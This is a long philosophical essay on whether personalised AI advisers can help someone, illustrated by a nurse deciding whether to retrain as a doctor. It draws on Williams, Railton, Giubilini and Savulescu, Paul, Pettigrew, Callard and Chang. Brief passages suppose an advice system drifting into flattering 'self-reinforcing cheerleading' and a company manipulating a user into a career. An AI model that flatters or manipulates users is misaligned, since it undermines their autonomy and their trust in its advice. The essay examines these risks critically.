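Deliberation can also change the set it starts from. A desire that rests on a false belief may disappear with the belief. Imagining an outcome in detail can also remove a desire or create a new one. Ana may stop wanting to be a doctor if she pictures herself at 42, the most junior doctor on a night shift, or she may want it more if she pictures explaining to a family a treatment that she chose. Williams allows that other people's persuasion can prompt such changes, and his account doesn't rule out a description written by an AI doing the same.

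"What a person already wants" can mean what Ana would list today, or everything she could reach by reasoning well from that list. Advice limited to the second meaning can still include a great deal that is new to her.

Williams also sets a limit on such advice. In Henry James's story about Owen Wingrave, Owen's family insists that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and no sound reasoning from what he cares about would lead him to enlist, but his relatives would still say there is a reason for him to do so. Williams thinks such claims are very probably all false. An assistant that tells Ana she has a reason to become a doctor because talented people ought to use their talents is making the same kind of claim, unless something she cares about connects her with that principle.

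The limit is less clear than it seems. *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons* considers whether the theory fails on its own terms, because it relies on the idea of a rationally sound route from a person's motives to a conclusion. Someone has to set the standard for soundness, and it may not come from the person's own desires. *The indeterminacy of desire and practical reason* highlights Williams's view that what a person has reason to do is partly indeterminate, in part because imagination rather than rules guides deliberation. Ana could reflect soundly and turn against medicine after imagining the night shift, or towards it after imagining the family. An adviser that describes only one of these scenes helps determine her conclusion, even if it appeals only to values she already holds.

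### Asking a better-informed self

Some philosophers have tried to describe where a person would end up if they reasoned well from their own starting point. They imagine an ideal adviser, a version of the person who is fully informed and reasons well, and take as guidance what that adviser would want for the actual person. In a LessWrong forum post updated in 2013, crazy88 and a co-author trace the idea back to Henry Sidgwick in 1874 and quote Peter Railton's 1986 version. For Railton, a person's good is what they would want themselves to want if they considered their situation with full and vivid information and made no mistakes in reasoning.

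The wording "want themselves to want" is deliberate. For example, someone going to the cinema should look up when the film starts. A fully informed version of that person would already know the time and so wouldn't want to look it up, but would still advise the real person to do so.

Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) uses a similar figure to explain reasons for action. On this view, Ana has most reason to do what a fully rational Ana would want her to do in her actual circumstances. Smith adds that a fully rational person would have made their desires fit together, dropping some and acquiring others, and that all fully rational people would agree about what to do in a given situation. Williams would not accept this last claim. If Smith is right, Ana's ideal adviser and a stranger's would tell her the same thing, and it would matter much less whose values the reasoning started from.

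A personalised AI adviser seems to roughly approximate this figure, since it has more facts than Ana and is supposed to work from her values. So the objections to ideal advisers matter here too.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, doubts that one mind could hold everything the adviser has to know. If some lives can be judged only by living them, and living one can leave a person unable to judge another fairly, Ana's ideal adviser would need thirty years as a nurse and thirty as a doctor, without either career distorting the adviser's judgment of the other. Sobel considers a model in which the adviser lives each life in turn, forgets it, and gets all the memories back at the end. But regaining so many memories at once might drive the adviser mad, and remembering a contented life as a nurse after a career as a doctor may be nothing like living it.

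crazy88's post recounts two more of Sobel's objections. A person's outlook changes, so the ideal version of Ana at 35 may give different advice from the ideal version at 55, and it's arbitrary to pick one. An adviser used to near-perfection might also look at Ana's limited life as we would look at our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that she would be better off dead.

crazy88 and the co-author reply by replacing the single adviser with a simulated parliament, in which several informed versions of Ana, each developed along a different path, would vote and bargain. This removes the amnesia, though no member has lived every life, and somebody still has to choose the members. They point out that if most of the possible paths drove her insane, picking members at random could produce "a vote by the mad". They also note that the procedure only has to help a machine learn roughly what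 a person values, not define what is good for them in every possible case. This weakens Sobel's objections against AI advisers, because Ana can learn something from a system that has only read many accounts of both careers.

Connie Rosati's 1995 objection is harder to answer by settling for an approximation. According to a review by Norlin (1995), Rosati argues that the improved self may be a stranger to the actual person. An adviser needs empathy to grasp how much it hurts friends to have their faults pointed out, but someone with little empathy may have no reason to care what an empathetic version of themselves wants. Norlin compares this to someone who hates chocolate and has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants them to. Rosati also doubts that anyone could fully appreciate both a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute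 insensitivity, because they would have to change so completely between the two that no settled character would be left to prefer either.

Norlin replies that this objection applies only to advisers who know everything. An adviser who knows what Ana could come to know is much less of a stranger. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies instead by counting a person's ideals among their present motives. If Ana already wishes she were bolder, the advice of a bolder Ana has a claim on her that the advice of a randomly improved Ana does not. This resembles Frankfurt's idea that people can want to have different desires.

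*Brandt's Definition of Good* (Velleman, 1988) argues that what a person wants after learning a fact depends partly on how it is presented, whether in words, pictures or figures. "Three in ten drop out" and "seven in ten finish" state the same fact, but Ana may well feel differently about retraining depending on which she reads. No single presentation is the complete and vivid one, so there may be no single answer to what she would want if fully informed. A language model can't avoid this problem, because it has to choose some wording for the fact.

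In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch asks where an ideal adviser's authority comes from. People read a clock in good light because they are then more likely to get the time right, and the time doesn't depend on how anyone reads it. Many defenders of ideal advisers deny that there is any such independent fact about what is good for a person, and hold that things are good for a person because of that person's desires. But then it is puzzling why the desires of an improved version of the person should count for more than the person's actual desires.

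A defender can answer with the example of the man who mistakes petrol for gin. He wants gin, so a version of him who knows the bottle holds petrol is a better guide to getting what he wants. This justifies correcting mistakes about the options. It doesn't obviously justify giving the adviser more empathy or more coherent desires, because a person may not regard their lack of either as a mistake. The more the adviser improves on Ana, the more she needs some further reason to listen to it.

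### An adviser that works from stated principles

Giubilini and Savulescu's artificial moral advisor avoids most of this because it improves very little. It would apply a user's principles to facts the user doesn't have.

1. The user states the moral criteria that matter to them. If they can't, the software asks what they consider right in various situations, works out rules from the answers and remembers them.
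2. It gathers the facts that these criteria make relevant, such as how a restaurant's suppliers treat their animals.
3. It works out what each option would lead to and how well that fits the criteria.
4. It recommends the best fit and can list the other options in order.

Giubilini and Savulescu model the software on Roderick Firth's ideal observer (1952), an imaginary judge whose reactions are supposed to determine what moral statements mean. Unlike Railton's adviser, Firth's observer is impartial and gives everyone the same verdict. The software has much of the observer's detachment but bases its advice on one user's principles.

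| Firth's ideal observer | The artificial moral advisor |
|---|---|
| Knows every non-moral fact | Gathers the facts that the user's principles make relevant |
| Can picture and use all of them at once | Processes much more information than its user could |
| Has no interests of its own at stake | Favours nobody, unless the user tells it to |
| Has no passions | Has no emotions, but may advise on which emotions suit a situation |
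| Judges consistently | Gives the same answer to the same request, criteria and facts |
| Is otherwise a normal human being | Is software, and leaves the rest to a normal human being |
| Gives a verdict that holds for everyone | Gives a verdict that depends on the user's principles |

They argue that the software would enhance people's autonomy as well as respect it, because people often lack the time or information to follow their own principles.

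They count the software's surprising answers as a strength. Their example is someone who wants to be altruistic in the way utilitarians recommend, which means doing as much good as possible for everyone alike. The software's advice is to give away most of their income. This person may decide that giving a lot is a duty after all, compromise on a third of their income instead of a half, or conclude that they never were a utilitarian. Philosophers call the goal of such adjustments reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's general principles and judgments about particular cases fit together. It is narrow if the person stays within one moral outlook and wide if they also weigh that outlook against its rivals. In all three outcomes, the person has learned from advice based entirely on their own principle how much they would have to give to follow it.

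O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022), in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, take the same example as a warning. People can become consistent by lowering their standards, and the freedom to fall short may be what lets them keep those standards high. Suppose the software reminds Ana every week that she values having a say in treatment but stays silent on ward rounds. She might start to speak up, or she might decide that having a say was never so important. Either would remove the inconsistency, so consistency alone can't show that she dropped the better principle. Her later regret might show this, but the software would have to check for it.

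In *Artificial Moral Advisors*, Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), among them Vallor, who wrote *The AI Mirror*, make an argument close to the second premise. They say that a user must already know what good moral advice is to tell it from bad, and that a user who knows this has little need for the software. This underrates the difference between recognising an answer and finding it. People often recognise a name they couldn't recall. Ana might see at once that training as a nurse practitioner fits what she cares about, even though she would never have thought of it herself.

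Advice that starts from a person's own values can teach her something new only if she sees why it fits those values. O'Neill and colleagues imagine Flora, who is thinking of giving up meat when her grandmother lovingly cooks her a chicken. The software recommends eating it. If Flora eats only because the software recommends it, she hasn't noticed that refusing would hurt her grandmother, and she will be no better at judging the next meal. If the software helps her see this, she can base her decision on that reason rather than on the recommendation.

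Liu and colleagues make a stronger argument about how people would use such a system. They expect users to accept the advice that suits them and reject the rest. A system that learned from these reactions would drift towards agreement, which they call "self-reinforcing cheerleading". This would reintroduce sycophancy in an adviser meant to hold people to their principles.

### Ana's principles turned into a ranking

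Suppose Ana enters the two values she has named, a say in treatment and a steady income, and gives them equal weight. The software scores each option from 0 to 10 on each value and averages the two scores. All the scores here are invented.

| Option | Say in treatment | Income over ten years | Average | Income over a career | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay a nurse | 3 | 8 | 5.5 | 5 | 4 |
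| Nurse practitioner | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Doctor | 10 | 3 | 6.5 | 9 | 9.5 |

Nurse practitioner ranks first over ten years, which would include the years of study, but doctor ranks first over a whole career. Ana's values, their weights and the facts are the same in both rankings. Only the period differs, and she never mentioned one when she said "steady income". If the designer has set it to ten years because most financial software does, the designer has in effect decided which career she should consider first.

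She could easily settle the matter herself if the software asked her. But she wouldn't know there was anything to settle, because a single ranked list looks like a calculation from her own values, and mostly it is one. O'Neill and colleagues argue that some form of this problem is inescapable, because designers make countless choices that affect the advice, including the order in which options appear, and no user could fully reconstruct them. They doubt that users could ever adequately confirm that such a system serves their own values.

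### An adviser that reads values from a record

Giubilini and Savulescu later came to think that advisers like their own treat a person's morality as static. With three colleagues, in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (2024), they propose a replacement called iSAGE, short for "individualized System for Applied Guidance in Ethics". Nobody has built it. It would work like this:

1. The user picks material about themselves, such as messages, private reflections, answers to questionnaires and conversations about dilemmas. They can add records of behaviour, including a calendar or bank account.
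2. A language model trains further on this material.
3. When the user asks for advice, the system describes them before it recommends anything. It might say that someone who made these choices puts one value above another and would therefore probably take the first option. It also gives its confidence and the evidence it relied on.
4. It follows how the user's priorities change, and points out where their conduct departs from what they say they value.
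5. The user accepts the description or rejects it.

The paper's example is Alex, who cares about family, calls her parents every week and visits every holiday. She takes a job with long hours and a lot of travel. The system detects from her calendar that the gaps between visits are growing and suggests video calls. It also shows her that over the past year her career has become more important to her relative to family, so she can consider whether she wanted this.

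The case for autonomy depends on self-knowledge. People who don't know what matters to them have less control over their lives, and looking inward is only one way to find out. Friends sometimes notice a pattern in someone's behaviour that the person has missed. People also tend to remember their past choices too favourably. According to the paper, even a user who rejects a description has had to think about whether it fits.

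The benefit to Ana could be large. Suppose she gives the system everything she has ever written, and it shows her a diary entry from when she was seventeen in which she longs to study medicine. She wrote the entry herself, yet it is news to her, and it contradicts her claim to the assistant that she never wanted to be a doctor. If the second premise means that advice drawn only from a person's own desires and beliefs, including past ones, can't give them anything they lack, the diary is a counterexample. A defender could restrict the premise to what Ana wants and believes now, but it would then hold only for advice that repeats her current opinions, because what follows from her present values can surprise her too, as the nurse practitioner option did.

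Without the diary, the same system might do harm. Its record would begin when she was nineteen and show that she chose nursing, stayed in it and abandoned two applications to medical school. The system could reasonably infer that becoming a doctor matters little to her. The record would not include the teacher's remark or her parents' lack of money, though both helped shape those choices.

Behaviour reflects lapses and constraints as well as values. Ana takes extra shifts every winter, which may mean that she cares about money, or that her mother can't pay the heating bill. The paper on iSAGE has this problem in its own example, where it interprets Alex's missed visits as a gap between her values and her conduct, and then also as a sign that her values have changed. Both could be partly true, but they call for different advice. Alex needs help to get home more often if she still puts family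 first, but if she now cares more about her career, she may want to think about that change or accept it. Her calendar isn't enough to choose between these interpretations, so either Alex decides or the software applies a rule that somebody wrote.

The paper itself raises several worries. An environmentalist who learns how badly they have fallen short might give up on the cause. Users may start to doubt their ability to describe themselves and attend only to the parts of their lives that software can measure. Forecasting someone's future character could also help bring it about.

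### Is there anything fixed to read?

Both designs assume that a person's values exist before the adviser looks for them. The iSAGE paper partly drops this assumption, citing Aristotle's view that people become just by doing just things and Sartre's that people exist first and define themselves by what they choose. It settles on treating the self as fairly stable over the short and medium term but changing over longer periods. That is plausible for choosing a restaurant but less reassuring for Ana, whose choice will affect the next thirty years.

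Liu and colleagues go further, arguing that people construct and reconstruct their values as needed, depending on their surroundings and the options available. They cite findings that moral judgments shift with details such as whether a harm comes from acting or failing to act, and whether it involves physical contact. They conclude that people are never free enough of such influences to enter their "true" values into a machine. They also think this flexibility helps people cope with new situations, so people might lose something useful if an adviser removed it.

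Research on simple economic choices has also found that people's preferences can depend on how they are asked. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets of roughly equal value, one with a good chance of a small win and the other with a small chance of a big one. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one when asked what each was worth. In the first experiment, 73% did so for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet.

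In a 2003 study, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec had students write down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, say whether they would pay that much for various goods, and then name the most they would pay. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Although these amounts were arbitrary, nearly all the students sensibly valued the keyboard above a cheaper trackball.

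This matters for a system like iSAGE because a consistent pattern of choices can start by chance. If Ana's first ward happened to be one where nurses never questioned doctors, she may have deferred to doctors ever since, and the software would treat that consistency as one of her values.

It matters for the artificial moral advisor as well. In the ten-year ranking, doctor ranks above nurse practitioner if Ana puts more than about 57% of the weight on having a say in treatment. Suppose she puts 50% on it when the software asks her to divide 100 points between the two values, and 60% when it asks how much pay she would give up to be able to prescribe. The recommendation depends on which question the designer chose, and there is no better reason to treat one answer as her real weighting than the other.

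These studies don't show that people have no values to find. They used small gambles and consumer goods, about which people may have had little reason to form a firm view beforehand. Ana probably knows without a questionnaire that she wants her patients to get better. Her values seem likely to be firm at this general level but much less firm about how many years of income she would give up to be able to prescribe medication, and ranking her options depends on trade-offs of that kind.

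A value that she forms while answering can still be her own. On a procedural account, whether it is hers depends on how she formed it, so a number she reached by thinking carefully about her life is more plausibly hers than one that came from the wording of a question. But an adviser that helped to form the value can't cite it as proof that the adviser only followed her lead.

### Where correction stops

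An adviser corrects Ana when it points out something that is a mistake by standards she already holds. She wants true beliefs about admissions, so a wrong figure is a mistake by her own standards, as the petrol was for the man who wanted gin. The same is true of an arithmetic error, an overlooked option she would recognise as good, and a false memory that her diary contradicts. In these cases the adviser can go well beyond what she said without bringing in anyone else's idea of a good life, although somebody still decided what to show her first.

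When a user's own standards don't settle a question and the software answers anyway, the answer depends on the designer's judgment. The software has to treat Alex's missed visits as a lapse or a change of heart, and assess Ana's income over ten years or thirty. When two of a person's principles conflict, it has to suggest which should take priority. The artificial moral advisor also has "moral filters", limits set by a panel of experts that would, for instance, stop it from giving advice on killing or stealing. Giubilini and Savulescu defend these filters by comparing them to the basic rules that liberal societies already enforce on everyone. That seems reasonable for murder, but Liu and colleagues point out that even a rule against racial discrimination could conflict with a user's wish to support minority-owned businesses.

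Giubilini and Savulescu describe software that follows the user's principles as a first step. They hope that later versions would help people develop better moral codes, serving as an adviser "and perhaps even persuader". To persuade, the software needs a standard for which codes are better. If that standard comes from Ana's own ideals, the software is still helping her become what she wants to be, but otherwise it is pressing ideals on her that aren't hers, as Owen Wingrave's family did to him.

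When a gap in Ana's values affects the result, the software could show her the gap instead of filling it. It could print both rankings and explain that they differ because she hasn't said how far ahead she is looking. It could show Alex her calendar, offer both readings and ask which is right. The designer would still decide which gaps to show, since nobody would answer questions about all of them. This approach also assumes that Ana has an answer, or can work one out from what she already cares about.

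## Can AI advice help when your present preferences do not settle the choice?

Even a perfect record of what Ana wants and values today might not settle whether she should retrain as a doctor. She may be unable to judge how good a doctor's life would be for her, and the training may change what she values. She may be trying to acquire a value that she doesn't yet understand. Or the two careers may be good in such different ways that neither is better. In any of these cases, an adviser's firm recommendation must be based partly on something other than her present preferences.

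### Outcomes you can't imagine

In *Becoming a Vampire*, L. A. Paul (2014) asks you to imagine that you have one chance to become a vampire. The bite is painless, modern vampires drink only the blood of farm animals, and all your friends have already changed. They love it and would never go back, but they can't explain why to a human. Paul argues that you can't rationally make this choice by comparing what the two lives would be like, because you can't know what being a vampire is like until you are one. Your friends' enthusiasm is weak evidence, since they now have vampires' preferences.

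Paul thinks some ordinary decisions have the same structure. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), a couple decide whether to have a first child by imagining life as parents. To calculate expected values, they need a value for each outcome. Paul allows rough estimates, as real people must use them, but argues that the couple can't even roughly estimate the value of what parenthood will be like for them, so they can't complete the calculation. She compares them with Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by Frank Jackson, who knows all the physics of colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Before Mary leaves the room, she can't know what seeing red is like, so she doesn't know whether it will delight or frighten her, or how strongly.

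Paul's *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019) defines a transformative experience as one that teaches people something they could learn only by having it, and that also changes what they most care about or how they define themselves. Tasting durian, a pungent fruit, does only the first. Becoming a parent, joining the army, becoming a lawyer or emigrating can do both. A transformative choice is a choice about whether to have such an experience. If becoming a doctor is also transformative, Ana had no basis for rating it at 100 when she calculated her expected values.

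Some critics think people can know more in advance than this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Elizabeth Harman argues that caring for a much younger sibling gives some evidence of what parenthood is like, and Amy Kind argues that someone with a good imagination can build on babysitting to imagine being a parent. Paul replies to Harman that for someone with similar enough experience, the choice may not be transformative at all. Ana has worked nights, comforted families and watched junior doctors closely, so she can imagine much more of a doctor's life than an accountant could. But she knows less about what it is like to choose a treatment herself and find out the next morning that it was the wrong one.

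People might also know how good an experience will be without knowing what it is like. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a mystery box that everyone enjoys looking into, though nobody can describe the experience. It's rational to look. People's reactions to parenthood vary much more, but Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that statistics can help here too. In his simplified example, 10% of parents rate parenthood at 10, 60% rate it at 3 and 30% at −12. Someone with nothing better to go on can use these shares as the chances for themselves:

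$$0.1 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 3 + 0.3 \times (-12) = -0.8$$

If they rate staying childless at 0, they should decide narrowly against having a child.

Paul objects that people who choose in this way give up their own point of view and face "a future determined by Big Data or Big Morality". Pettigrew replies that figures about other people can be good evidence about oneself, whereas someone who simply follows society's moral norms learns nothing about their own values. Pettigrew's reply seems right as long as the person asks how far the figures apply to them. Paul's worry has more force if Ana just accepts the average an assistant gives her.

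It is also hard to know which average to use. In Sarah Moss's example, as Pettigrew tells it, someone gives Pettigrew a 0.7% chance of dying within a year because that is the rate for everyone alive. The rate for men, or for people aged 35, may be quite different. Moss holds that until this person can rule that out, they don't know the chance is 0.7% and can't base a decision on it. Ana would be a new doctor, a late starter and a former nurse, and each of these groups may rate the job differently. An AI could look for people very like her, but it might find only a few dozen, and those who dropped out may have written less. Even so, the reports it finds are better than a guess, and Moss's standard seems too strict for decisions that people have to make anyway.

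Paul suggests asking instead whether you want to discover what the new life is like and who you will become. Ana can answer that today. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this reason can seem out of place when other people are involved, as when someone has a child to find out what parenthood is like. The question also wouldn't help Ana choose between two transformative options, such as medicine and emigrating, because she would discover something either way.

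An assistant can help Ana without knowing how she would feel. It can find accounts by nurses who retrained, dropped out or turned down a place, so that she doesn't read only the success stories. It can also suggest small trials. Edna Ullmann-Margalit recommended approaching big decisions through reversible steps, such as living together before marrying. Ana could shadow a junior doctor for a week of nights and take an evening course in chemistry. But she can't try out being responsible for a patient's treatment, and she would be years into her training before she learned what that is like.

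### How much say does a future self get?

Even if Ana knew exactly what a doctor's life was like, she would still face a problem if living it changed what she wanted. Pettigrew gives the example of Aneri, who is choosing between a police job and a conservation job. She values some freedom at work, so today she would find police work frustrating. But research he cites suggests that police training makes people value conformity more, so she would probably come to like the job.

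His proposal is that people treat themselves as a group of past, present and future selves. They take the score each self would give an option and average the scores, with a weight for each self. The weights add up to 1. To apply this to Ana, leave aside her risk of dropping out and suppose that retraining scores 4 by her present values, because she cares a lot about free evenings and a steady income. By the values she would have as a doctor, it scores 9. Staying a nurse scores 6 by both. If her future self gets weight *w* and her present self gets the rest, then

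$$\text{retraining} = 4(1 - w) + 9w = 4 + 5w \qquad\qquad \text{staying} = 6$$

Retraining scores higher than staying when *w* is above 0.4. For example, retraining scores 5.5 when *w* is 0.3, so she should stay, and 6.5 when *w* is 0.5, so she should apply.

An AI might estimate the scores, but only roughly. The digital twins predicted people's answers to new questions poorly, let alone their values ten years later. If Ana would really score that life at 7 once she was a doctor, her future self's scores would need more than two thirds of the weight for retraining to come out ahead.

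Even exact scores would not settle how much weight each of Ana's selves should get. Her present preferences need not settle it either, because they belong to one of those selves, and the doctor she would become might set the weights differently. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) similarly argues that people's preferences about their own preferences often change along with those preferences, so consulting them raises the same question again. Only the present Ana can decide, so the weights are hers to set. But she has to make up her mind about them, so an assistant can't look up the answer in her old messages.

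Pettigrew thinks rationality places few limits on the weights, but he offers reasons against making them all equal, since equal weights can make it too easy to adapt to anything. For example, someone might be able to either fight an injustice or learn to approve of it. If they fight, their past, present and future selves all score the result at 4. If they give in, their past and present selves score the result at 2, but their future self, who has come to approve, scores it at 9. With equal weights, giving in averages 4.33 and fighting averages 4, so giving in comes out ahead. He therefore suggests that people may give more weight to selves whose values are closer to their present ones. Ana could then give more weight to a future self who still cared most about her patients than to one who had come to care mainly about status.

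Past selves can have a claim too. Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to decide partly by what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew thinks it is at least permissible, especially if an earlier self made sacrifices from which one now benefits. Suppose that Ana gave up her weekends at seventeen to study science, and would then have scored medicine at 9 and nursing at 3. If her past self gets a weight of 0.2, her present self 0.5 and her future self 0.3, retraining scores 6.5 and staying 5.4. If her past self gets no weight and her present self gets 0.7, staying wins by 6 to 5.5. Finding her old diary could therefore change what Ana should do even if it didn't affect what she wants today.

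According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul objected in 2022 that the method treats people's future selves as strangers and assumes we can compare scores between selves. A doctor who reports a satisfaction of 9 may be no more satisfied than a nurse who reports a 6 if doctors just use higher numbers. These problems also affect any software that uses the method, such as an assistant that averages satisfaction surveys.

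Pettigrew also shows that the answer can depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. In his example, adopting a girl called Sophie scores 2 and not adopting her scores 1. But the score for adopting falls to 0 if he separates the cases in which Sophie turns out to be an introvert or an extrovert, and lets the parent's values shift as they find out which. His solution is to describe the outcomes in enough detail to cover everything that any of one's selves will ever care about. Nobody could give an assistant descriptions that complete, so whoever decides what to leave out affects the result.

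If the assistant sets the weight at 0.5 because equal shares look fair, it has in effect chosen medicine for Ana. It could instead tell her that medicine is the better choice only if her future self gets more than 0.4 of the weight, and explain what she would probably come to care about more and less. She could then consider whether that is too much weight to give to someone she has not yet become.

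### Why being glad afterwards doesn't settle it

An assistant might try to avoid the question of weights by telling Ana, "If you retrain, you'll be glad you did," but an accurate forecast of this kind can support both options. By the scores above, she would be glad she retrained, since as a doctor she would score medicine at 9 and nursing at 6. If she stays in nursing, she will be glad of that too, because she will still score nursing at 6 and medicine at 4. People often adapt to whatever they chose, much as people with adaptive preferences adjust to what they can get.

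Pettigrew finds two faults in reasoning from later gladness. It ignores what the person wants now, and it relies on whether they will prefer the result to the alternative rather than on how much they will value the result. He illustrates the second fault with two menus. On the first, you take a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and you get the sorbet. On the second, you take a pill that makes you hate lemon sorbet and hate chocolate ice cream slightly less, and you get the ice cream. With the sorbet you will wish you had the ice cream, and with the ice cream you will be glad you don't have the sorbet. The sorbet menu is still obviously better, because you get a dessert you love instead of one you hate.

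Later gladness is also a poor test of whether an influence respected someone's autonomy. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging people towards good decisions, would judge a nudge by whether the people it affects approve of it. Pettigrew, drawing on work by Paul and Sunstein, imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to make him adopt a child he firmly doesn't want. He comes to love the child, and when he learns what the government did, he is glad it did so. The nudge passes Thaler and Sunstein's test but seems incompatible with his autonomy. An AI company that pushed Ana into medicine could likewise cite her gratitude ten years later as evidence that it had respected her autonomy.

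This is a difficulty for accounts on which people are autonomous if they endorse their own preferences, because people may endorse a preference at one time and not at another. If they only need to endorse a preference while they have it, an influence doesn't undermine their autonomy as long as it makes them approve of the preferences it gives them. If they need to endorse it beforehand, many contented parents are not autonomous, because they wouldn't have endorsed a parent's preferences before the child arrived.

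A forecast of regret would still be useful. If most nurses who retrained wished they hadn't, Ana should lower her estimate of 9. But she learns more by asking people how good they find each life than whether they are glad they chose it.

### Working towards a value

So far Ana has faced a single decision about whether to become someone with different values. In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard argues that people often change their values gradually and on purpose. One of her examples is a student who takes a music class in order to love classical music. Since the student doesn't love it yet, she can't be listening out of love for it. But if she comes only for an easy grade, she isn't trying to love music.

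Callard proposes that the student acts on a proleptic reason, a provisional reason for pursuing something good that she can't yet fully appreciate. Callard describes this limited understanding as an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The student's reason combines the real value of music, which she is pursuing, with something that can move her now, such as a teacher's approval or a treat she has promised herself. She knows these incentives aren't what is good about music, and expects to need them less as she learns to hear more.

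The student is trying to acquire a particular value, whereas someone who chooses for the sake of discovery is not. Callard objects that wanting to discover something gives no reason to prefer one discovery to another. The student also works at the change herself, unlike Aneri if she joins the police and simply absorbs her colleagues' outlook. Callard thinks even parenthood is less of a leap than Paul suggests, since many people spend years thinking and learning about it first.

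Suppose Ana admires a senior doctor who enjoys puzzling cases and doesn't rush to diagnose them. Ana suspects there is something good in this, but uncertainty about a patient only makes her anxious. If an adviser asked her to rate that uncertainty, she would give it a low score, and the adviser would count it against medicine. If she aspires to share the doctor's attitude, she might take a course in diagnosis and work through cases she finds uncomfortable, at first partly to impress him.

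An AI could help a good deal with this. It could give her increasingly difficult practice cases, explain what an experienced doctor would notice in them, and find doctors' accounts of how their own attitude to uncertainty changed. It could also ask her every few months what she now sees in the work, so that she can tell whether her understanding is growing. But she has to come to appreciate the value herself, and the AI can't prove to her beforehand that she will. If the course bores her in the third week, the AI also can't tell from a list of her present preferences whether she hasn't learned enough yet or is finding out that this work isn't for her. Lang's proposed adviser would model both who a user is now and who they hope to become, but it too would have to interpret the boredom.

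A sceptic can object that a provisional reason may be a reason to pursue something worthless. Someone joining a cult may also sense a good they can't yet grasp and trust the people who claim to see it. A few years later they may be certain they were right. Callard can reply that aspirants are trying to understand a value correctly, so they can discover that they were mistaken. But as they change, such mistakes may become harder for them to notice. So Ana has reason to keep talking to people who left medicine as well as to the doctor she admires.

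### When neither option is better

Ana might know both lives well and expect her values to stay the same, yet still be unable to rank the two lives. Ruth Chang's "The Possibility of Parity" (2002) examines such cases. Suppose Ana thinks that becoming a doctor is neither better nor worse than becoming a nurse practitioner. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary for nurse practitioners would make that the better choice, just as adding a coin to one of two equal piles of money would make it worth more. But if Ana learns of the higher salary and is no closer to a decision, the options don't seem to be equal either.

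Some philosophers, including Raz, conclude that such options can't be compared. Chang thinks they can, and that they are on a par, a relation other than better, worse or equal. If the doctor's job were made worse in small steps, with slightly longer hours each time, it would eventually be clearly worse than the other job, and Ana could then compare the two. Chang argues that such a small change can't make the difference between options that can be compared and options that can't. If so, Ana can compare the original jobs too. A critic may suspect that this argument is flawed, because a similar one seems to show that removing one grain at a time never stops a heap of sand from being a heap.

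Others explain hard choices without adding a new relation. Donald Regan argued in 1997 that one option is always better or the two are equal, so someone who can't rank them lacks some relevant knowledge. John Broome argued the same year that "better than" is vague, as "bald" is, so there may be no definite fact about which career is better. Chang replies to the ignorance view that people can be unable to rank even the tastes of two drinks, though they should know their own preferences there. She replies to the vagueness view that we can settle by an arbitrary rule whether to call a man bald, whereas tossing a coin between two careers seems to leave something unresolved. Broome's side can answer that this is only because careers matter more. The ignorance view deserves the most serious consideration in Ana's case, since she has never done either job.

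If one option is better and Ana doesn't know which, she should keep looking into it, but if the options are on a par, further research won't rank them. Chang thinks Ana can then make one of them right for her by committing to it. If she commits to medicine, having a say in treatment comes to matter more in her life, and she becomes someone for whom medicine is the better choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with Paul's examples, in which the experience that follows the choice changes the person. For Chang, "the making of the choice itself transforms you".

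It is not obvious how anyone can create a reason by an act of will, and anyone who could might be able to justify anything. Chang limits this power to cases where a person's other reasons don't settle the choice, so Ana couldn't make a terrible career right just by committing to it. A sceptic may still say that commitment only makes people more determined, which would help Ana through six years of training but wouldn't show that she had chosen correctly.

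Software that ranks options by score can't show that two options are on a par, because one score must be higher than the other or equal to it. The software that worked from Ana's two values gave nurse practitioner 7 and doctor 6.5 over ten years, and it would have recommended nurse practitioner however little that half point meant to her. It could check for parity by asking her whether a small improvement to either option would decide her choice. If neither improvement would, a ranked list is misleading.

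Lang, who accepts Chang's account, suggests that a personalised adviser could help someone find out whether they face a hard choice. It could also remind them of past commitments and why they made them, and show what each option would involve in their circumstances. It could then say plainly that both options are reasonable and that it knows of no fact that would decide between them. If it says this too early, Ana may never hear about a grant for mature students that would have changed her mind. If it always proposes more research, she may put off choosing for years. And if it names a career just to be helpful and she goes along with it, she will have drifted into it without committing to it.

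## Can an AI challenge a person without taking over the decision?

An adviser could question Ana and leave the answers to her, which would avoid both choosing for her and agreeing with whatever she says. Philosophers have proposed several advisers of this kind, but they disagree about how much the adviser should know about the person and how strongly it should challenge them.

### An assistant that asks questions

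Lara and Deckers (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, model their assistant on Socrates, who compared himself to a midwife because he helped other people bring forth their own knowledge. In their design, the user proposes an answer, the software tests it, and the user makes the final decision. They mainly want the user to get better at reasoning, whereas the artificial moral advisor reasons for its users and gives them a result.

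They list six kinds of help. If Ana said that she was too old to retrain, the assistant could offer all of them:

- Facts: it asks what she is basing this on and shows her the ages at which people start medical school.
- Concepts: it asks what "too old" means. She might mean too old to get a place, to cope with the nights or to earn back the fees.
- Logic: if she argues that a colleague failed at 38 and so she would too, it points out that she is generalising from one person.
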